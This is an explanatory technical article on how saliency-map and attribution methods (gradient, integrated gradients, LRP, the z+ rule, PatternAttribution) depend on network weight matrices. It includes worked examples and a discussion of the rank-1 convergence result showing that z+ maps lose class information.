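# How saliency and attribution methods depend on the weight structure of the networks they explain

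## What is a saliency map, and how do the network's weights enter it?

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each element of an input, meant to show how much each element mattered for a chosen output of a neural network. For an image classifier, the elements are pixels, and the map has the same height and width as the image. For a text model, the elements are tokens, the words or word fragments the model reads. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names for it, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map. Developers use saliency maps to debug networks, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

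The simplest saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the slopes of that function are the network's gradient with respect to the pixels. They therefore used the gradient in place of the weights. The larger a pixel's gradient, the more a small change to that pixel affects the score. The maps contained information about where objects are. With no location labels in training, the method reached 46.4% error in a 2013 object localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner. But locating an object is different from explaining the network's decision, which is what most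 users want from a map.

### The network as a chain of matrices

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, use a compact notation for the networks in question. Write h_0 = x for the input. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix and then applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero:

h_l = ReLU(W_l h_(l−1))

The last layer, number n, usually has no ReLU, and its outputs are the logits, the raw scores for each class. A bias (a constant that a neuron adds to its sum) fits into W_l as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Convolutions fit too, since a convolution is equivalent to multiplication by a large matrix.

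Saliency maps normally explain a class's logit, which is its score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. They use the logit because a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall, a problem Simonyan and colleagues encountered when they searched for images that maximise a class's score.

A very small network shows all the parts at work:

u1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

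u2 = ReLU(x2)

y = u1 − u2

Its first matrix W_1 has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its second, W_2, is the single row (1, −1). At the input x = (1, 1), the hidden units are u1 = 2 and u2 = 1, so y = 1. As long as both inputs are non-negative, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged and y = (x1 + x2) − x2 = x1. The second input feeds both hidden units but has no effect on the output, because the minus sign in the last layer cancels it.

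To get the gradient, take the layers one at a time. ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where it is negative. Let M_l be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer l that fired and a 0 for each that did not. This is the mask of the layer. A small change in h_(l−1) then changes h_l by M_l W_l times as much. The chain rule multiplies these factors together, and passing the signal from the output back to the input transposes each matrix, so that a weight which carried input j to neuron i now carries a signal from neuron i to input j:

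∇f_k(x) = W_1ᵀ M_1 W_2ᵀ M_2 … W_(n−1)ᵀ M_(n−1) W_nᵀ v_k

Here f_k is the logit of class k, and v_k is a vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, which selects the class. The backward pass evaluates the formula from right to left. In the small network, it starts with W_2ᵀ = (1, −1). Both masks are open, so they leave this vector unchanged. Multiplying by W_1ᵀ, whose rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), then gives (1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), so the gradient for x2 is correctly zero.

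This chain alternates between the weight matrices W_l, which are fixed after training, and the masks, which change with the input. At x = (3, −1), for example, the second hidden unit is off, so M_1 has the diagonal (1, 0) and the gradient becomes (1, 1), although no weight has changed. For any single input, all the masks are fixed and the network acts as one linear function. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, therefore describe a ReLU network as a generator of functions, one for each data point.

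The masks also depend on weights, but only those of their own layer and earlier layers. The weights of the last layer therefore enter the gradient only through the factor W_nᵀ v_k at the far right. This is also the only factor that differs between classes, and every other factor multiplies that difference before it reaches the pixels.

### Element-wise products, singular values and rank

The element-wise product, written ⊙, multiplies two arrays of the same shape entry by entry, so (2, 3) ⊙ (4, −1) = (8, −3). Applying a mask is an element-wise product with an array of zeros and ones. Each output entry depends only on the two entries at its position, whereas in a matrix product every output is a sum over inputs, so contributions can cancel, as they did for x2.

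Singular values measure how a matrix stretches space. A 2 × 2 matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values σ1 and σ2 are the half-lengths of the ellipse's long and short axes. They are 3 and 0.5 for the diagonal matrix with those entries, and about 1.62 and 0.62 for W_1 above.

If σ2 is zero, the ellipse collapses into a line segment and the matrix has rank 1. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has singular values 5 and 0. It sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), (0, 1) to (4, 2) and (1, −1) to (−2, −1), which are all multiples of (2, 1). A matrix with singular values 5 and 0.01 has rank 2, but it still sends most vectors close to a single line, which is why Sixt and colleagues look at the ratio σ1/σ2.

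Suppose the product of all the matrices between some late layer and the input has rank 1. Then any signal passed back from that layer reaches the pixels as a multiple of one fixed pattern. Display software rescales each saliency map before showing it, so the viewer sees the same picture for every class, at most with the positive and negative colours swapped.

### Three formulas, with and without signs

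Several methods use the gradient chain unaltered and differ in what they do with it afterwards. The plain gradient map is

∇f_k(x)

and the gradient ⊙ input map multiplies this by the input itself:

x ⊙ ∇f_k(x)

In the small network at (1, 1), the gradient and gradient ⊙ input both give (1, 0), but they differ when the input values are unequal. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a linear model that predicts future capital as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so another dollar adds more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, they contribute 105,000 and 10,000 to the total, so the first now ranks higher. Ancona and colleagues call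 the first kind of attribution local and the second global. Both are valid, but it is a mistake to read a gradient map as a list of contributions. The factor x in gradient ⊙ input comes directly from the image and does not depend on the weights.

Both formulas fail where the network has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient ⊙ input, although the input clearly raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ (a black image, say) to the input:

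(x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f_k(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to f_k(x) − f_k(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

The weight matrices stay the same along the line and only the masks change, so integrated gradients is an average over many chains built from the same W_l. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input up or down does not switch any neuron on or off. With a zero baseline, the masks therefore stay the same too, and integrated gradients equals gradient ⊙ input exactly. The small network has no biases, so its map at (1, 1) is again (1, 0).

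The user chooses the baseline, and a different baseline can give a different map. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method in this family depends on a choice of reference input, path, way of perturbing the input, definition of a feature's absence, or rule for distributing a quantity inside the network. They conclude that a heatmap means little unless its user also reports the choices behind it.

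A saliency map can keep the sign of each score, usually by showing positive and negative scores in two colours, or it can show only the absolute value. At x = (3, −1) the small network has y = 2 and a gradient ⊙ input map of (3, −1), because the first input raised the output by 3 and the second lowered it by 1. The absolute version, (3, 1), no longer shows that the second input lowered y. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and then, for colour images, the largest value over the three colour channels, a convention that *Playing the network backward* (2026) still follows. Sixt and colleagues add up the absolute channel values instead. Ancona and colleagues left the absolute gradient map out of their comparison because it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, computed their similarity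 scores with and without signs, and in tests that replace trained weights with random ones the two can lead to very different conclusions.

### Replacing the matrices

Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look noisy, and many researchers have tried to improve them by altering the backward pass itself. These are the modified backpropagation methods. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to split a classifier's output into contributions from single pixels. Their method, LRP for short, starts with the logit as a stock of relevance at the output. Under its basic rule each neuron i hands its relevance R_i down to its inputs, in proportion to what each input j contributed to the neuron's sum:

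R_j = Σ_i (w_ij h_j / Σ_k w_ik h_k) R_i

This kind of backward pass is still a product of matrices. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write it as the product that gives the gradient, with each layer's matrix of derivatives replaced by a matrix of the shares in the formula. The LRP rule determines how those shares are calculated. The z+ rule, for instance, counts only positive contributions.

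Doubling all the weights of a layer doubles that layer's factor in the gradient chain but leaves its LRP matrix unchanged. The weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the LRP matrix, so the doubling cancels and only the proportions between weights (and between activations) matter. Binder and colleagues prove a related bound for LRP-β, a family of rules in which β sets how strongly negative contributions count. However large the weights are, the largest singular value of a layer's matrix, σ1, is at most √R · (1 + √2 β), where R is the number of neurons in the layer. The comparable bound for the gradient grows with the size of the weights. However, the bound on σ1 does not fix its ratio to the second largest singular value, σ1/σ2, which determines whether different signals stay distinguishable.

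Some modifications cannot be written as a fixed matrix. The deconvolutional network, an older visualisation method, matches the gradient except at the ReLU, as Simonyan and colleagues showed. In an example with numbers from *Saliency Maps*, four neurons have the values 1, 0, −1 and −10 before the ReLU, and the signals coming back to them are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. The gradient keeps only 0.4, because only the first neuron had a positive value before the ReLU. The deconvolutional network keeps 0.4 and 1.1, because both are positive. Its mask depends on the returning signal itself, so the backward pass is no longer linear.

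### When basic LRP is the gradient again

In ReLU networks, the basic LRP rule gives exactly gradient ⊙ input, although it doesn't look like a derivative. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues proved this in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016). Kindermans and colleagues also proved it, and Ancona and colleagues then derived it from a more general result.

The argument goes layer by layer. Suppose that at some layer each neuron's relevance is its activation times its gradient, R_i = h_i g_i. The denominator in the LRP formula is the neuron's sum before the ReLU, z_i. Substituting gives

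R_j = h_j Σ_i w_ij (h_i / z_i) g_i

The ratio h_i / z_i is 1 for a neuron that fired, because h_i = z_i, and 0 for one that did not, because h_i = 0. The ratio therefore equals the mask, so the sum is the gradient with respect to h_j, and R_j is again activation times gradient. This pattern holds at the last layer, where the relevance starts out equal to the logit, and so it holds at every layer down to the input.

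The small network confirms this. The output y = 1 gives relevance 2 to u1 and −1 to u2. Then u1 splits its 2 equally between x1 and x2, and u2 passes its −1 to x2. The total relevance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

Ancona and colleagues state the result with conditions, and these are easy to misquote:

- The only non-linearities are ReLUs. (The proof by Kindermans and colleagues also covers max-pooling, a layer that passes on the largest value in each neighbourhood.)
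- The small constant ε, which implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, is negligible.
- Biases count in the denominator and take their own share of the relevance.

The last condition affects the scores. If a neuron receives 2 from its single input and has a bias of −1, it outputs 1, and gradient ⊙ input gives that input a score of 2. LRP gives the same score if its denominator includes the bias (2 − 1), but a score of 1 if the bias is left out. Some summaries, including Sarpong and Commey's, state the equivalence for networks without biases, which is narrower than necessary. Ancona and colleagues require networks without biases for a separate result, the match between LRP and a method called DeepLIFT. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) points out that the equivalence still holds with convolution, batch normalisation and pooling, because each can be written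 as a fully connected layer.

The equality fails for other activation functions, sometimes by a large margin. The sigmoid function outputs about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio h/z is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP maps of sigmoid networks concentrate on a few features and are not meaningful.

Basic LRP also inherits a weakness from gradient ⊙ input. Suppose a model computes x1 − x2, where x1 holds a signal plus a disturbance and x2 holds the disturbance alone. With a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 5, the input is (6, 5), the output is 1, and the map is (6, −5). The subtraction removes the disturbance from the output, but the disturbance remains in the map because the element-wise product multiplies the gradient by inputs that still contain it. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) traces the noisy look of such maps to this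 effect.

Sixt and colleagues therefore group basic LRP with the gradient methods, and anyone criticizing modified backpropagation has to specify which rule they mean.

If the small network has a second class with logit u1 + u2, only the last row of weights differs between the classes, yet the gradient at (1, 1) changes from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Here only one matrix lies between the last layer and the input, and the gradient at the input still differs between the classes. In VGG-16, an image classifier often used in tests, there are fifteen such matrices, and a modified rule may have replaced all of them. The map at the pixels may then not reflect what the last layers do.

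## Why do rules that pass back only positive contributions lose the later layers?

The z+ rule replaces every matrix in the backward pass with one that has no negative entries. It shares out relevance like the basic LRP rule but counts only positive contributions. Write [a]⁺ for the positive part of a number, which is a itself if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The rule is then

R_j = Σ_i ([w_ij h_j]⁺ / Σ_k [w_ik h_k]⁺) R_i

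The fractions for layer l form a matrix Z_l⁺, with one column for each neuron i and one row for each input j. Each column adds up to 1, because a neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. (If the neuron has a positive bias, the bias may take a share too.) The whole map is

Z_1⁺ Z_2⁺ … Z_n⁺ v_k f_k(x)

which starts from the logit on the right and reaches the pixels on the left. This chain has no ReLU masks, but a neuron with activation zero contributes nothing to the next layer and so receives no relevance from it.

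In the two-input network at x = (1, 1), y = u1 − u2 = 2 − 1. The z+ rule ignores the negative weight on u2, which cancels x2, so it assigns all the relevance to u1 and splits it equally between u1's two inputs. The resulting map is (0.5, 0.5), whereas gradient ⊙ input and basic LRP both gave (1, 0).

Even the size of the negative weight doesn't affect the rescaled map. If the weight is −0.1 instead of −1, the output becomes x1 + 0.9 x2, so the second input matters almost as much as the first. But the z+ map becomes (0.95, 0.95), which looks the same as before after rescaling.

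This loss occurs in a network of any depth. In such a small network, positive weights in the last layer still affect the map. For the second class, whose logit is u1 + u2, the z+ rule gives (1, 2), so the two classes have different maps. With more layers, that difference also fades.

### Why researchers wanted positive maps

The rule appears under several names. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derived it from Taylor's theorem in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* and used it in every layer except the first. It also belongs to the LRP-αβ family, whose rules multiply the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule. Excitation backpropagation, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), uses the same rule but treats the shares as probabilities. A random walk starts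 at the class neuron and moves back one layer at a time, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. A neuron's score is the probability that the walk passes through it.

Montavon and colleagues wanted maps whose scores add up to the network's output and are never negative. They had in mind a network whose output measures how much of some object is present. If that output is zero, such a map must be zero everywhere, whereas a map with signed scores could contain large positive and negative scores that cancel. They acknowledged that ruling out negative scores amounts to assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. The two-input network breaks this assumption because u2 is evidence against y.

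They also acknowledged that a map can have both properties without being good. A map that spreads the output evenly over all pixels has both, and so does one that assigns the whole output to the first pixel.

Montavon and colleagues got encouraging results with the rule. In one experiment, a network with two layers of non-linearity had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9, and the maps covered the right digit. But this network was shallow and had only one output, so maps for different classes could not be compared. The researchers also tested the rule on photographs with two deep classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet. The maps of the two networks looked very similar, which the researchers took as a sign that the method works with different architectures. However, the maps would also look similar if they depended mostly on the edges and textures that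 early layers detect. And where a photograph shows a single kind of object, a map that doesn't depend on the class can still highlight that object.

According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial on LRP, α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but α = 1, β = 0 (the z+ rule) was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. This gave users a reason to choose the z+ rule for deep networks, where it loses the most information about the later layers.

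### What happens when positive matrices multiply

Suppose the backward pass through every layer uses the same 2 × 2 matrix A, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). If one class starts with the relevance vector (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), their maps are the two columns of the matrix product. The table shows how these columns change as layers are added, the cosine of the angle between them (1 when they point the same way), and the ratio of the singular values.

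| Layers | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Cosine | σ1/σ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.838 | 3.4 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.984 | 11.3 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.9999 | 126 |

After one layer, the classes disagree about which input matters more. After four layers, no viewer could tell their maps apart.

The columns get closer together with each layer because each new column is a weighted average of the old ones. The first column of A², for example, is 0.7 times (0.7, 0.3) plus 0.3 times (0.4, 0.6), which gives (0.61, 0.39), a point between the two original columns.

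Sixt and colleagues describe the same process geometrically, treating the columns of the first matrix as arrows from the origin. Since the columns have no negative entries, the arrows lie in the positive quadrant (or its equivalent in more dimensions) and span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix adds up non-negative multiples of these arrows, so the new arrows span a narrower cone inside the first. With every layer, the cone shrinks towards a single line. A matrix with negative entries can produce arrows outside the cone, because it can subtract one arrow from another. For example, (0.7, 0.3) − (0.4, 0.6) = (0.3, −0.3), which lies outside the cone.

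### The theorem and its exceptions

Sixt and colleagues turn this picture into a theorem. Take an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on, whose shapes allow multiplication. The theorem has the following conditions:

- The sizes of the matrices stay below some bound, and no matrix has a column of zeros.
- The matrices settle down as the sequence continues: those of any given shape approach a limit, entry by entry.
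- In the limit, no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. For non-negative columns, orthogonal means that there is no row in which both have a positive entry.

Under these conditions, the product approaches a rank-1 matrix c γᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Hajnal (1976) and Friedland (2006) had already proved similar results for square matrices.

Convergence requires that the matrices mix the columns, and orthogonal columns can prevent this. For example, the identity matrix has columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and multiplying it by itself any number of times changes nothing, so two different signals stay different.

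The proof follows the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Let s_n be the cosine of this angle after n matrices.

We first show that s_n never decreases. Each new column is a sum of positive multiples of the old ones, and the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. Substituting this into the cosine formula gives s_(n+1) ≥ s_n. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so s_n converges.

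If this limit were below 1, there would be two cases. In the first, some pair of columns stays closer together than the widest pair, and mixing that pair into the new columns raises s_n by a factor greater than 1. In the second, the angles between all pairs approach the same value. The columns then point in different directions, so their sum is strictly shorter than their combined length, which also raises s_n by a factor greater than 1. If the matrices keep mixing the columns, the factor stays above 1 by a fixed margin infinitely often, and s_n would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. So the limit must be 1, and the columns end up pointing the same way.

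The theorem as worded is slightly too strong, because the last lines of the proof also exclude a case that the wording omits, a limit in which some column has only one non-zero entry. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) has no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns, but its powers approach the matrix with rows (0, 2, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which has rank 2.

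This gap does not affect the z+ rule, because each column of its matrices adds up to 1, and a shorter argument works for such matrices. The overlap of two columns is the sum, over all rows, of the smaller of their two entries. If any two columns of a layer's matrix overlap by at least δ, adding that layer multiplies the largest difference between columns of the product by at most 1 − δ. The convergence is therefore exponential as long as the overlap stays above some fixed positive value. In the matrix A above, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so each layer shrinks the difference to 0.3 of its previous size. The first entries in the table differ by 0.3 after one layer, 0.09 after two and 0.0081 after four.

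### What the last layer can still change

Once the chain has become c γᵀ, every signal from the later layers reaches the pixels as a multiple of the pattern c. Under the z+ rule, each column of the product sums to 1, so columns that point the same way are identical and γ contains only ones. The map is then f_k(x) times c. The last layer sets the logit f_k(x), which affects the overall size of the scores and reverses their sign if it is negative. Rescaling the map for display removes the size, so only the sign of the logit still affects the result. Sixt and colleagues found that the map sometimes changed sign when they replaced the last layer's weights with random ones.

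But the pattern c varies between images because the shares in each Z_l⁺ depend on the activations. The first few layers affect it most, since multiplying by the later matrices keeps the result inside the cone generated by the columns of Z_1⁺. A z+ map can therefore follow the outlines in an image closely and change from one image to the next, while showing almost nothing about which class the network chose or why.

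A real network has a finite number of layers, so its chain only approximates a rank-1 matrix, and in principle some information about the class always survives. In the four-layer example, that information is in the third decimal place, which is too small to see on a colour scale.

### How many layers does it take?

The theorem is about infinite products of matrices, but VGG-16 has only sixteen layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the shapes of VGG-16's layers, starting from the last layer as the backward pass does. They treated all convolutions as 1 × 1, so a 3 × 3 kernel connecting 256 channels to 128 became a 256 × 128 matrix. After each multiplication, they computed the median cosine similarity between the columns of the product.

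They tried matrices with only positive entries, matrices with half the entries zero and the rest positive, and stochastic matrices, whose entries are shares that add up to 1. In all three cases, the cosine approached 1 exponentially. After about seven multiplications, any difference between the columns' directions was too small for floating-point numbers to represent. The zeros slowed this down only a little.

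The width of the layers helps to explain why the number is as low as seven. Each new column is a weighted average of a hundred or more old ones, and averages over so many vectors differ little from one another. In a trained network, however, the shares depend on the learned weights and on the image. If a few large shares dominate each column, the average effectively covers fewer vectors and convergence is slower. The simulation therefore makes fast convergence plausible for trained networks but can't establish it. Sixt and colleagues also measured convergence in trained networks, using a metric they called cosine similarity convergence, and found it there too.

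According to Sixt and colleagues, the matrices of dense layers, in which every neuron connects to every input, meet the conditions of the theorem. The matrix of a 1 × 1 convolution does not, because the convolution combines only the channels at a single position of the image. Columns for different positions are therefore never nonzero in the same row, which makes them orthogonal, and the theorem excludes orthogonal columns. Convergence then happens separately at each position. The later layers lose their influence on how relevance is divided among the channels at a position, but they can still make one position brighter than another.

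Larger kernels mix neighbouring positions. A 3 × 3 kernel spreads relevance one step in every direction, so distant positions begin to mix only after several layers, and convergence across the whole image is slower than in dense layers. How much slower depends on the size of the feature map (the grid of positions that a layer works on). In ResNet-50, another common image classifier, the last group of convolutions works on a 7 × 7 grid. Three 3 × 3 convolutions can carry relevance from any position on this grid to the centre, so relevance from all positions overlaps there. Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole image in this network.

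They expect the same in recurrent networks, which apply one layer repeatedly to a sequence. Written out, these repetitions form a long chain of layers, where non-negative matrices should also converge. They did not measure how fast this happens.

### Does deep Taylor decomposition justify the rule?

The z+ rule came with a mathematical derivation, and researchers have cited that derivation as a reason to trust the maps. It starts from Taylor's theorem. If a function f is linear between two points x and x̃, then

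f(x) = f(x̃) + ∇f(x̃) · (x − x̃)

Montavon and colleagues call a point x̃ where f(x̃) = 0 a root point. It can be thought of as the image x with the object removed. Given a root point, the output f(x) is a sum with one term for each input, and that term is the input's relevance.

For a deep network, finding a good root point is slow and may fail. Montavon and colleagues therefore look for a separate root point for each neuron, which is easy. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2x1 + x2 − x3) outputs 2 at x = (1, 1, 1). Shrinking the inputs with positive weights by the same proportion brings the output to zero when x1 and x2 are both 1/3. Each has moved by 2/3, so the relevances are 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 for x1 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for x2. The third input has not moved and receives nothing. These are exactly the shares of the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions because the search for a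 root leaves the inputs with negative weights unchanged.

Repeating this through many layers also requires assuming that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive number that hardly depends on the activations. Montavon and colleagues expected this number to bring high-level information from the upper layers into the map, but very little of that information reaches the pixels in a chain that converges to rank 1.

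Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, found that the derivation does not support the rule. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each region. The Taylor formula above is guaranteed to hold only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not relax this requirement, because the region allowed for a layer's root point is never larger than the linear region of the rest of the network.

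What the theory then implies depends on how the root points behave. If they stay fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f_k(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

If the root point is zero and has no relevance of its own, this is gradient ⊙ input. That is awkward for the theory, because Montavon and colleagues wanted something more stable than the gradient.

If the root points move with the input, as they do under the z+ rule, the formula contains an extra factor that describes how they move. The theory places almost no restrictions on this factor, and a suitable choice of it can produce any map. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore permits every other rule as well as the z+ rule, and gives no reason to prefer the z+ rule.

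Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the root points lie, using a small network with three layers, ten neurons per layer and random weights. They compared the gradient at 1,000 random inputs with the gradient at the corresponding root points. For each of the four rules they tested, including z+, some root points had a different gradient from their input and so lay outside that input's linear region. Some produced the same network output as the original input, so they could not be used to explain that output. One small untrained network is enough to refute a general claim, but it does not show how often this happens in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

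A rule can be useful even if its derivation is flawed, so Sixt and Landgraf's analysis removes an argument for z+ maps without showing that the maps are wrong. The case against the maps is based on the rank-1 theorem and on tests with trained networks.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already called deep Taylor decomposition an inappropriate foundation for LRP. It argued that maps ignore the class because only active neurons can receive relevance, so the same neurons receive non-zero relevance whichever class is explained. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and gradient maps support their objection. The gradient also passes only through active neurons, which are the same for every class, yet gradient maps change with the class. LRP maps ignore the class because the way relevance is distributed among the active neurons converges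 to the same pattern for every class.

### A reply from the authors of LRP

The developers of LRP noticed part of the problem early. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the 2017 tutorial advised using few fully connected (dense) layers, because with many, the relevance loses its connection to the concept that the network predicts. This fits the theorem, since convergence is fastest in dense layers.

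Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) responded to the convergence result. Samek is one of LRP's original authors. They had tested saliency methods on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects such as cubes and spheres, and found that LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 highlighted the objects each question was about particularly well. They suggested that the effect Sixt and colleagues describe may predominate only in very deep networks. That is reasonable, since the theorem describes a limit and gives no depth at which convergence becomes a problem. Their response does not address the later criticism of deep Taylor decomposition.

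Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.47% accuracy. They compared 1,000 z+ maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same type and with maps for a different question. The map highlighted other objects when they changed the question, but it did not visibly change when they explained the wrong answer instead of the right one.

The network's design explains both results. It attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of positions in the picture before the later layers process them. A different question therefore changes the activations, which change the shares in the z+ matrices, so the map can highlight the right object without any information from the layers that choose the answer. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that if the network were altered to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", its z+ maps would not reflect the change.

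## How does the relation between successive weight matrices change the map?

A chain of non-negative matrices loses information at almost every layer. If the matrices contain negative entries, any loss depends on how each layer is oriented relative to the next.

The matrix diag(3, 1), which has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, stretches the horizontal axis threefold and leaves the vertical axis unchanged. Its singular-value ratio σ1/σ2 is 3. Applying it twice gives diag(9, 1), with a ratio of 9. Following it with diag(1, 3), which has the same singular values but stretches the vertical axis, gives diag(3, 3), with a ratio of 1. If the second matrix instead stretches along a direction 45 degrees from the horizontal, the ratio is about 5.4. The product of ten copies of diag(3, 1) has a ratio of 59,049, while the product of five copies each of diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) has a ratio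 of 1. The theorem on non-negative chains does not cover these two matrices because their columns are orthogonal.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as U Σ V, where V rotates the incoming vector (and may reflect it), the diagonal matrix Σ stretches it by the singular values, and U rotates the result. In a product of two layers, (U_1 Σ_1 V_1)(U_2 Σ_2 V_2), the factor V_1 U_2 determines how the directions stretched by Σ_2 line up with those stretched by Σ_1. Inter-layer alignment is the degree to which the directions that each layer stretches most line up with each other.

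In more than two dimensions, a product can also lose information without any such match. The matrices diag(1, 1, 0) and diag(1, 0, 1) both have σ1/σ2 = 1, but their product is diag(1, 0, 0), which has rank 1. ReLU masks are also diagonal matrices of zeros and ones, so we cannot predict what a chain will do from the singular values of the weight matrices alone.

### Replacing weights by patterns

Alignment matters especially for PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two modified backpropagation methods from *Learning how to explain neural networks*. Both are meant to remove the disturbances that basic LRP leaves in its maps.

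In the earlier example, x1 contains a signal plus a disturbance, x2 contains only the disturbance, and the output is x1 − x2, so the weights are w = (1, −1). The signal lies along (1, 0), and the −1 only cancels the disturbance. If the disturbance were twice as large in x2 as in x1, the weights would have to be (1, −0.5), even though the signal is the same. The weights therefore show how to filter the input rather than where the signal is.

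PatternNet and PatternAttribution estimate the signal's direction, called the pattern, from data. For a neuron with weights w and inputs h, Sixt and colleagues write it as

a = cov(h) w / (wᵀ cov(h) w)

where cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its diagonal holds the variance of each input, and its other entries measure how pairs of inputs vary together. If the signal has variance 1 and an independent disturbance has variance 4, cov(h) has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by w = (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the denominator is 1, and the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be.

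PatternNet runs the backward pass of the gradient but replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern. PatternAttribution replaces them with the element-wise product w ⊙ a, which is also (1, 0) here. For a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 5, PatternAttribution's map is (1, 0), whereas basic LRP gave (6, −5).

Because the covariance comes from data, a network with the same weights can get a different map if the user estimates the patterns from different images. For VGG-16, the researchers estimated the patterns from half of the ImageNet training set, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors.

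To test the patterns, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input to each neuron in VGG-16 and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could predict the neuron's output. If the estimate is good, the prediction should be poor. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weight vectors were hardly better than those based on random directions, while the patterns removed much more of the information about the output.

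The researchers also tested whole maps by dividing each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and replacing each patch with its average colour, starting with those the map scored highest. The network's confidence in its original prediction fell fastest when the patches were replaced in the order given by PatternAttribution's maps.

These are good results, but neither experiment compares the maps of different classes. A pattern can describe its own neuron well and still be nearly parallel to the patterns of the other neurons in its layer. The patch experiment follows only the class the network first predicted, so a map that ignores the class could still do well.

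### Patterns as one step of power iteration

Power iteration is a standard way to find the strongest direction of a matrix C. It starts from any vector v and repeatedly replaces it with Cv, rescaled to length 1. If one eigenvalue is larger than the others, nearly every starting vector turns towards its eigenvector exponentially fast.

Apart from its scale, the pattern formula is one step of this procedure, with C = cov(h) and the neuron's weights as the starting vector. Sixt and colleagues conclude that all the patterns in a layer turn towards the direction in which the layer's inputs vary most.

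For example, if cov(h) has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), its eigenvalues are 9, along (1, 1), and 1, along (1, −1). Two neurons with orthogonal weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have patterns (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.976. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is 1 for the weight matrix and 9 for the pattern matrix.

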